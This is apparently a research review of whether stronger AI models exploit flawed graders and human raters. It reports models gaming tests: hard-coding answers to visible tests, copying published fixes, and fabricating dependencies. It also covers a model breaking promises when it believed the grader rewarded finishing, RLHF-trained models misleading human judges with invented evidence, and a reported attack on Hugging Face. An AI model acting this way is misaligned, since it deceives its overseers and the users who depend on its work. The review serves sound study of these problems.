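Burns and colleagues warned that human errors could be easy for a student model to imitate. To test how much this could matter, they varied which labels were wrong while keeping the number of wrong labels the same. The student's accuracy often improved throughout training when the errors were random, but it learned to reproduce the errors much faster when they were on the longest questions.

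In the most extreme version, they added the supervisor's verdict to the end of every question, so the student could match the label by copying the verdict. On average, students recovered 0.2% of the difference in accuracy, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. The students presumably had the same knowledge in both cases, but the added verdict made copying easy.

With the original labels, Burns and colleagues improved results by changing the training objective to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors. When the verdict was in the question, the same method recovered only about 5% on average, with a wide margin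 of error.

Human raters probably fall between these cases. A model doesn't see their verdicts in advance, but it may have read enough to predict that people will like a confident answer. The poor result on ChatGPT preferences doesn't measure this directly, because the training labels came from a small model and the "correct" answers were human preferences. A student that recovered the whole difference would have learned to predict people's choices, including their mistakes.

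A later theoretical paper, *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), analyses a simplified learning problem and also suggests that the kind of error matters.

The teacher's error there is part variance, which would change if the teacher had trained on a different sample, and part bias, which would remain. If an imperfectly tuned teacher's errors are mostly variance, a student of the right size and settings can always reduce its error faster than the teacher does as data grows, but if they are mostly bias, this is possible only in some cases. Errors from tired raters are more like variance, and errors from raters who all like confident prose are more like bias.

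The proposed explanations for why students outperform their teachers don't require the student to prefer the truth. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes an earlier theory in which the student improves on its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), other explanations assume that the student has more capacity, that its training penalises complexity more heavily or differently, or that training stops before it absorbs the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training a strong model for too long on weak labels. A developer who keeps training until the score stops rising loses some of this protection against the teacher's errors.

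### Mistakes where the supervisor can't see them

A strong student could also behave well wherever its supervisor can check and badly elsewhere. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for this by giving students two conflicting goals. A weak model taught each student to recognise the more harmless of two responses. In one version, training also rewarded the student for harmful choices. In another, the student also learned from examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

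The researchers then found the cases that a student got right without the second goal but wrong with it. They calculated the share of these in which the strong model's confidence was above 75% and the weak model's wasn't. This share rose as the difference in capability between the two models grew. Training a model of intermediate strength first, then using it to supervise the strongest one, reduced the problem only somewhat.

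Yang and colleagues call this deception, a strong word for a pattern in where a model's errors fall. The pattern could also have a simpler cause. A stronger student knows more things that its supervisor doesn't, so more of its errors will fall in those areas by chance. If those areas make up 20% of the test for one student and 40% for another, random errors would produce scores of 20% and 40%. To show that stronger students err disproportionately in these areas, a study would have to compare each score with the one expected by chance.

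The result is still a problem for anyone relying on the supervisor, because the supervisor can't correct mistakes in areas it doesn't understand. But the researchers supplied the conflicting goal, so the experiment doesn't show that strong models would develop such a goal from flawed ratings alone.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested more directly whether a model acts on what it thinks will score well. They fine-tuned copies of a model on made-up documents about what different parties prefer. Most of the documents concerned coding habits that make little difference to quality, such as using single or double quotation marks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy used double quotation marks in 70%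 of its programs and the second in 40%, the effect of the grader's preference would be 30 percentage points.

Describing only the grader's preference doesn't work, because a model may assume that everyone else shares it. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Giving the parties opposite preferences rules out the assumption that they agree.

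To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party every time. But on the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the grader's preference had an average effect of 86 points on one coding habit, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, the effect was 15 points, compared with 2.

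The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities. None had received safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their preferences between those other parties changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on some longer ones.

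Højmark and colleagues then moved from testing coding habits to testing whether the model would choose honesty or finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
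|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. When the model believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke its promise less often than the early one did. Training had therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded, rather than simply making it less honest. A test in which the model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports produced a similar pattern.

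A model's written reasoning sometimes makes explicit whether it is pursuing the rater's intent or the rater's score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a late version of o3 that was asked for a random odd number and answered 4 after noticing a stray note indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. But counting how often such reasoning appears can miss a change in behaviour. On a separate set of tests, the early and late versions mentioned the grader in almost the same share of runs (30–32%).

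This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader's preferences, but weaker evidence about the effect of capability. All four versions came from the same training run, so model size can't explain the trend. However, the later versions had both more training and, presumably, more ability. As with Thaman's pair of DeepSeek models, the comparison mainly isolates the effect of later training.

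A late version might also have absorbed the documents better, or remembered them more often because it reasoned for longer. The researchers found that none of these explanations adequately accounted for the trend. The small changes in the model's preferences between other parties support this conclusion, since better memory should have made those changes larger too. Still, the researchers studied only one training run, and they worry that future models may notice that somebody has altered their beliefs.

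Safety training might have reversed some of the change before o3's release, but there is reason to doubt that it would reverse all of it. Rogero describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat also became more deceptive in other ways. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats, but not from more complex tasks.

### Asking a model not to cheat

If a model cheats because it has misunderstood the task, clearer instructions should reduce the cheating. METR tested this with o3 in June 2025, and *METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reproduces the results. METR asked o3 to make a program run faster, using several versions of the prompt that each added a different instruction. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat.

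| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 14 of 20 (70%) |

None of these instructions came close to stopping o3 from cheating on this task, but the samples were too small to rule out a useful benefit. Even if an instruction had reduced the true cheating rate from 80% to 50%, an experiment of this size would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. The rise to 95% also doesn't show that asking for intended methods backfired. If the instruction had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

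METR had picked a task on which o3 was especially likely to cheat. The model eventually cheated in all 21 ordinary runs of that task, compared with 0.7% of runs across a broader set of software tasks. The results therefore show how instructions work when a model is very likely to cheat, and may not apply to typical requests.

METR also asked o3 whether a plan it had made to cheat on another task followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can recognise what a user wants and do something else. The problem here also differs from the one Christiano raised, that predicting people's behaviour doesn't reveal their goals, because o3 identified the goal correctly. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably said that its exploits were what the user intended. It also gave its answers after making the plan, so they don't prove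 that it was thinking about the user's wishes at the time.

METR varied only the prompt, so its experiment can't show whether a stronger model would respond differently. The closest comparison with a later model is Zhong and colleagues' test of GPT-5, in which changing the instructions almost eliminated cheating. That effect is far larger than any METR found, but the tasks and wording were different, so it doesn't establish that newer models are more likely to follow instructions. Rogero reports that AI agents still sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat, even while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning. He also cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one coding benchmark. This matches o3's rate without added instructions, but a single rate can't show how much clearer instructions would have helped.

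A model told not to cheat might stop because the user objects or because it infers that the grader will penalise cheating, and the prompt alone can't show which. Researchers could find out by combining the two methods. They would give one copy of a model documents saying that the grader penalises cheating, give another copy documents saying that the grader rewards any passing result, and tell both not to cheat. If only the first copy obeyed, the instruction would have worked mainly as a clue about the score.

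## How newer models behave when automated tests are the rater

Much of the evidence on recent commercial models comes from coding, where a test suite can rate thousands of programs without anyone reading them. The conflicting results that Rogero lists come largely from such tests. Cursor found more cheating in newer models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found more cheating in more capable models, except for Anthropic's Claude models. *SpecBench* found smaller gaps in more capable models. The two exceptions favor different companies, so they aren't easily explained by one company training its models better than the other.

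### Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones

For *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software from written specifications. The reference versions ranged from a parser for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000. Agents could run a set of visible tests, each checking one feature, as often as they liked. The hidden tests combined features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in a single query. The hidden tests are fair, because the specification requires these combinations and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

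Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap was roughly 100% minus the share of hidden tests passed. A model that passes 60% of the hidden tests, for example, has a gap of about 40 points. Finding that models with higher MMLU scores have smaller gaps is therefore almost the same as finding that they write better software.

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, even when incompetence causes it. In one run, an agent's database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for each feature couldn't share information with the rest. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate.

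Another run looks much more like exploitation. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, asked to write a compiler, wrote a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure discarded the genuine compiler because its visible score was lower. Codex's ability to write a compiler hadn't changed, so the gap between visible and hidden scores grew from 10 points to 97 because of selection on the visible score.

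When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. They suggest that such tests help an agent that has the skill but doesn't know what matters, and can backfire when the combinations are too hard for it.

The largest gaps were on long programs. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the 90th percentile of the gap grows by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although code size explained only about a fifth of the variation. On this estimate, doubling the length of a program adds about 8 points, so a better model whose worst gaps are 8 points smaller would lose that advantage if people asked it for programs twice as long. One strong model, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, still had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search procedures.

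Of the studies in this section, *SpecBench* comes closest to measuring the gap between rated and actual helpfulness, because its hidden tests check whether the software works. Its results give users a reason to prefer a stronger model for a given task, even if stronger models do better only because they are more competent.

### Looking up the published fix

Besides the audit of Claude Opus 4.8, Jain reports Cursor's tests of several models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of real bugs whose fixes are public. Cursor tested each model with ordinary access, then with the project history removed and internet access limited to software packages. The table shows some of the results. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how long a model works before it answers.

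| Model | Ordinary access | Restricted access | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.5% | 74.4% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

At the highest effort setting, the score rose by 14.8 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 with ordinary access, but by only 6.0 points, about 40% as much, with restricted access. The models did get better at fixing bugs, but by less than their ordinary-access scores suggested, as the exploitation view predicts.

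The GPT models are a weak counterexample at best. With restricted access, GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4 at the "xhigh" setting and slightly higher at the "high" setting. The newer model was hardly any better at these tasks, so we can't use the two to tell how the gap changes as models improve.

Skill at fixing bugs also predicted the loss poorly. Of the 18 combinations of model and effort in Cursor's table, 11 scored between 71.6% and 76.1% with restricted access, and their losses ranged from 0.3 to 7.5 points. With restricted access, Opus 4.8 on low effort scored a little below Opus 4.6 on maximum effort, but it lost 5.2 points, while Opus 4.6 lost 0.3. So something besides the ability to fix bugs must have changed between the two versions. The newer model may have been more likely to look for answers, or better at finding them.

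More thinking time sometimes increased the loss too. With the same weights, GPT-5.5 lost 1.1 points on medium effort, 2.6 on high and 3.4 on "xhigh". Opus 4.8 lost around 4 or 5 points on the three lower settings and roughly twice that on the top two.

Cursor has a stake in these results because it trains Composer and recommends its own private benchmark as an alternative to public ones. But it also reported that Composer lost 20.7 points on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, the largest loss in the study. Jain warns that the results depend on the prompt, and that cheating attempts increased when models were prompted to keep working without stopping.

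*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check on Cursor's figures. While repairing the original SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers, from Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI, found that a frontier model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub, the main site that hosts such code, blocked, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss of about a third. Cursor's figures for Opus 4.8 on the original benchmark imply a loss of about a quarter of the tasks it had looked up, if all the lost points came from those tasks. The similar result supports Cursor's account of how much looking up fixes can inflate a score, but it covers only one unnamed model, so it can't confirm that the problem is growing.

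Dan and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 5 make a steady rise look less likely. When they left the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5%), whereas Cursor's auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had found the published fix online in 57% of runs. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the conditions differed. Dan and colleagues had already rewritten many task descriptions and removed the fixes from the project histories, and they ran Opus 5 in Anthropic's own coding tool.

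The rewriting may matter a lot. Dan and colleagues classified 141 of the original 731 tasks as having tests that required something the description never mentioned. In one task, the description implied that an agent could report an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". An honest agent could follow the description and fail, while an agent that found the published fix would pass. Some of the points that models lose without internet access may therefore reflect missing instructions. Cursor tested the original version of SWE-bench Pro, so its results probably include some of this effect.

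A copied fix also may not create a gap at all. If the published fix works, the user gets a working program, and the output is as helpful as its rating suggests. The score is misleading only as a measure of how the model would do on a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Jain notes that using a real project's surrounding context can be a legitimate part of the job. Cursor's results are therefore good evidence that benchmarks overstate some newer models' ability, but weaker evidence that the models' outputs have become less helpful than they look.

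Even a repaired benchmark can overrate outputs. Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the tasks in the new version, but *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined a sample of 100 of those tasks and found wrong fixes that passed the tests on 23. One of these fixes handled only the 16 database queries used in the tests. The 23% is the share of sampled tasks on which a wrong fix can pass, not the share of Opus 5's fixes that are wrong.

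### Shortcuts on possible and impossible tasks

The Reward Hacking Benchmark uses tasks that a model can complete honestly or by taking a shortcut. Thaman tested 13 models on jobs such as cleaning data or searching a large log for certain records. A shortcut might be a file in the folder with the answers already worked out. He scored correctness and exploitation separately, because a model can take a shortcut and still give the correct answer. He also ran harder versions of the jobs, which had the same shortcuts but required more work to complete honestly. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

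| Model | Success rate | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

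Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were almost equally successful, but o3 used an exploit in 11.8% of standard tasks and Opus 4.5 in none. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploitation was only about 0.26, which could easily be due to chance. The more successful OpenAI models in the table exploited more, while exploitation among the Claude models rose and then fell.

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and pretraining, so they are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. R1-Zero's success rate was only 3.4 points higher, but its exploit rate was 13.3 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9 to 17.4. That interval is probably too narrow, because Thaman treats the steps of each task as independent. Still, the difference was similar on all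 four types of task. The models' training also differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to reinforcement learning. Thaman attributes the low exploit rates of models such as Opus 4.5 to their developers combining reinforcement learning with other training for safety and helpfulness.

Exploit rates went up for all 13 models on the harder tasks, where a typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12. Whether the rate increased more for stronger models depends on whether we measure the increase in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. The rate for o3 rose by 7.8 points, compared with 3.2 for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's rate more than quadrupled while o3's grew by about two thirds.

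*ImpossibleBench* tests the extreme case of difficulty, using tasks that no honest solution can pass. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5, the highest-performing model they tested, cheated on 54.0% of one set of impossible software tasks. More capable models generally cheated more on those tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Part of this trend may reflect weaker models being unable to rig the tests. Thaman considers *ImpossibleBench* a measure of whether models can fabricate a solution, and his own benchmark a measure of whether they will take a shortcut they don't need. I think this distinction is a little too sharp, since models that could cheat in *ImpossibleBench* still had to choose to do it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated more than its successors on both benchmarks, even though the tasks were very different, which makes it less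 likely that the decline was a quirk of either one.

Zhao and colleagues describe another benchmark, EvilGenie, which adapts short programming problems so that agents can tamper with the tests. They report that AI judges detect this tampering better than hidden tests do. Hidden tests can miss it because an agent that tampers with a test can also write a correct program, which would pass them. Because a search for cheating can miss bad software that an agent wrote in good faith, the choice of measure affects which failures are found.

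### Cheating can distort estimates of capability

The clearest case is still GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated its time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) at 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. When METR excluded the cheating runs, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

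The estimates vary so much partly because of how METR calculates them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a logistic curve relating success to task length, then finds where the curve crosses 50%. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon is eight hours. Suppose counting its cheating as success raises the second figure to 70%. The log-odds of success then fall from 1.39 at one hour to 0.85 at eight hours, or by 0.18 per doubling of task length. At that rate, the curve reaches 50% after another 4.7 doublings, so the horizon becomes about 210 hours, 26 times as long as before.

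METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Whether this supports the exploitation view depends on which estimate of the model's time horizon we believe. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the 11.3-hour estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If that estimate is right, the model that cheated most wasn't the most capable. METR doubts that GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmarks OpenAI shared with it. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

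The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for a trend more directly in tests where models had to find hidden text by breaking into simulated computer systems. Each task had rules about which systems were in scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear tendency for more capable models to do so more or less often. AISI explains that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not only on its capability.

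That seems plausible, but AISI's evidence couldn't rule out a moderate trend. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic. A relationship is easy to miss with only five models when they also differ greatly in other ways.

### Opportunity

Studies disagree partly because they give models different opportunities to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of METR's runs on one early benchmark, but gained almost nothing from internet access in Cursor's tests. When Thaman made the shortcuts harder to reach, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

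The opportunities an environment offers can't explain why models behave differently in it. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 had the same access in Cursor's tests, and Opus 4.5 and o3 had the same shortcuts available in Thaman's. However, a more capable model may be able to use more of those opportunities.

Closing one route doesn't always stop a model from cheating. When Dan and colleagues blocked network access, some agents that couldn't download a software component fabricated a substitute. Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and an open-weight model called Inkling all did this. Their programs passed in the agents' own workspace but failed in a clean copy. Rogero describes a much more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

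### Difficulty

Harder tasks increased exploitation for every model in Thaman's benchmark, and longer programs increased the largest gaps in *SpecBench*. Consistent with this, secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. These findings suggest that if people give harder work to better models, the problem could grow in practice even if it shrinks on a fixed benchmark.

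Cursor found that stronger Opus models cheated more on a fixed benchmark. If models cheated only when they got stuck, stronger models would cheat less, because they get stuck less often. Opus 4.8 also looked up the published fix for many problems that it could apparently have solved without help. It seems to have done so because it was convenient.

### Training

Differences in training could explain the widest range of results: why Opus 4.5 and o3 behaved so differently despite similar success rates, why R1-Zero exploited so much more than V3, and why the Claude models' cheating fell after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

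Training could also teach models to look up answers. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit that found 60 training environments that revealed some form of the reference solution. In one collection of coding tasks, agents fetched the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions, even after the developers had removed the fix from the project history. In another, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from network downloads. A model trained on those rewards would learn to search for published fixes. If the developer then fixed those environments, its next model might search less, even if it was more capable.

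This could explain why Opus 4.8 looked up so many fixes and Opus 5 so few, but that is a guess. Developers rarely publish enough about their training environments for outsiders to check. The explanation is also hard to disprove, since any rise can be attributed to bad training and any fall to good training. To test it fairly, a developer would have to train models of several sizes in the same leaky environments, then repeat the training with the leaks fixed. If the larger models learned to exploit the leaks faster, capability would matter as the exploitation view predicts. If all sizes learned equally fast, changes in the environments over time would matter more than capability.

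For now, the comparison of Opus 4.5 with o3 suggests that capability alone doesn't determine whether a model exploits automated tests. Opus 4.5 is highly capable and left most of the available shortcuts alone, so capability doesn't automatically lead to exploitation. But o3 used the shortcuts even though it knew how to do most of the same tasks, so models don't necessarily stop exploiting tests as they become more capable.

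### Detection

Undetected cheating could explain the zeros for Opus 4.5 or the flat trend in AISI's results, but it can't easily explain the increases that Cursor and *ImpossibleBench* report.

AISI treats its own rates as lower bounds because its AI monitor may have missed some attempts to cheat. Asking the models was also unreliable, since they didn't consistently admit to cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

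Cursor's comparison of scores can reveal cheating that nobody noticed, because a model that relied on it loses points when access closes. It can still miss cheating through routes that remain open, or on tasks the model would have solved anyway. Thaman's detector, however, can flag an unnecessary shortcut even when it had no effect on the score. Running both on the same models would show whether the Claude models had low exploit rates in his benchmark because they rarely cheated or because his rules missed exploits.

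## Whether people approve more wrong answers from better models

Most of the experiments so far used automated raters, which make different mistakes than people do. To learn whether people approve more wrong answers from better models, researchers would need to show people wrong answers from weak and strong models and count how many they approve from each. No study of recent models seems to have done this, though several have measured part of it.

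### Training one model to win approval

Wen and colleagues compared human approval of two 7-billion-parameter models before and after training. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

People then judged outputs for 250 questions from each dataset, without knowing whether each output came from before or after training. For the passages, 35 judges, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

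The training did not use these verdicts. For question answering, one setup used a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and another used a general reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses from two models. For programming, a program scored a point if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study found that the judges mostly relied on a few simple tests.

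| Setup | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so the gap grew by roughly as much as approval did. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. That rate therefore can't have risen because the model solved the easy questions and left the hard ones.

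The table also shows which mistakes the judges made more often. Undeserved approvals raise both the approval rate and the error rate, while undeserved rejections lower the approval rate and raise the error rate. If accuracy stayed the same, the increase in undeserved approvals is half the sum of the two rises, and the increase in undeserved rejections is half the difference between them. With the task-specific reward model, that means about 11 more undeserved approvals and 5 more undeserved rejections per 100 outputs, so the judges had also become worse at recognising right answers. In the other two setups, nearly all the extra errors were undeserved approvals.

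The false approval rates were measured on about 100 questions per setup, so the true increases could be about 13 percentage points larger or smaller. The programming result also depends on only ten judges, and the increase in their error rates is barely significant (p = 0.049). But the judges weren't getting careless, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it made up was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that judges wrote. On one problem, the trained model's wrong program passed every test a judge tried but only 26.8% of the full test set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the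 judge's first test.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the false approval rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed scores caused the larger rise, although the question-answering result has another explanation. Training on correctness rewarded only the choice of answer, so the arguments stayed unconvincing. Judges often said they were unsure, which counted as rejection. The programming result is better evidence, because judges became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better.

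These results show what optimisation pressure can do to a model of one size, but not whether a larger model would mislead people more. Wang's experiment with AI judges also found large rises in false approvals, but they weren't consistently bigger for the larger policy.

### When the model can't find the right answer

The question-answering models had little chance of learning to answer correctly. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given any of the passage text. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting model chose the same answer letter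 about 98% of the time.

This makes the experiment more like *ImpossibleBench* than like ordinary work. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by arguing better for whichever answer it picks.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passages to both the model and the general reward model. They also switched to a newer base model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now increased from 49% to 72% as the reward model's score rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose, so by their definition there was no reward hacking.

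A gap can grow without meeting that definition. Their experiment also had no human judges, so it doesn't show how often people would approve the 28% of answers that were still wrong. If the false approval rate rose as it did in the original study, from 46.7% to 70.2%, approvals of wrong answers would still fall from about 24 to 20 per 100 answers, because the model made far fewer errors.

The criticism weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They didn't rerun the programming training or the training with the task-specific reward model.

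In a reply printed with the critique, the original team says that cutting long inputs is common in reinforcement learning software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. The second point has some merit, because people often rate answers about documents they haven't read, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that answers.

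### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models of different sizes from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and transforming information, such as reformatting it. They sorted responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses were refusals and any other replies that didn't answer the question.

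Larger models, and models with more training on instructions or feedback, were right more often. They also avoided fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. But they gave plausible wrong answers to many of the questions that earlier models had avoided.

The gap can widen even on fixed tasks if newer models try to answer questions that older models avoided. Suppose an older model gets 50 of 100 questions right, avoids 40 and gets 10 wrong, while a newer one gets 65 right, avoids 5 and gets 30 wrong. People approve every right answer, 40% of the wrong ones and none of the avoidant ones. The gap between approved and right answers then grows from 4 points to 12, and the wrong share of approvals rises from 7% to 16%. This happens because the newer model gives more wrong answers, even though they are no harder to catch.

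Raters may have encouraged the guessing. Zhou and colleagues note that training on feedback usually penalised hedging. Because a guess wins approval more often than an admission of ignorance, a model could learn to guess without any plan to deceive. The exploitation view predicts trained habits of this kind. However, wrong answers also became more common with size among models without such training. Those models' avoidant replies were often text that couldn't count as an answer, so part of the increase came from larger models learning to answer in the right form.

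The study also asked people, mostly non-experts, to label outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. They rarely approved wrong answers to easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. Elsewhere, there was almost no level of difficulty at which people could safely rely on their own checking. They could tell which questions were hard, but this didn't make them reject more answers.

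Zhou and colleagues report accuracy for each model, but they break down people's approvals of wrong answers by difficulty, not by model. Their study therefore can't show whether people missed more of GPT-4's errors than of GPT-3's.

The models are also old. The same team published a collection of examples in which newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had similar faults. But those examples were chosen because they show the faults, so we can't use them to estimate how common the faults are, and those models are now about two years old too. No one seems to have repeated the human study with models from 2025 or 2026. The results for the models are best read as a description of models at the time, since developers who discouraged refusals can also train models to admit ignorance. The results for people may hold for longer, because people haven't become much better at checking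 hard answers since then.

### What people miss

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest reasoning errors for both people and AI models to detect. Unlike a contradiction, a missing premise isn't on the page for a reader to see. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent writing and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can't tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced unless someone checks the sources, and that preference data is usually collected without this check.

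If better models stop contradicting themselves but still leave things out, people will catch a smaller share of their errors, even if the models do nothing to exploit their raters.

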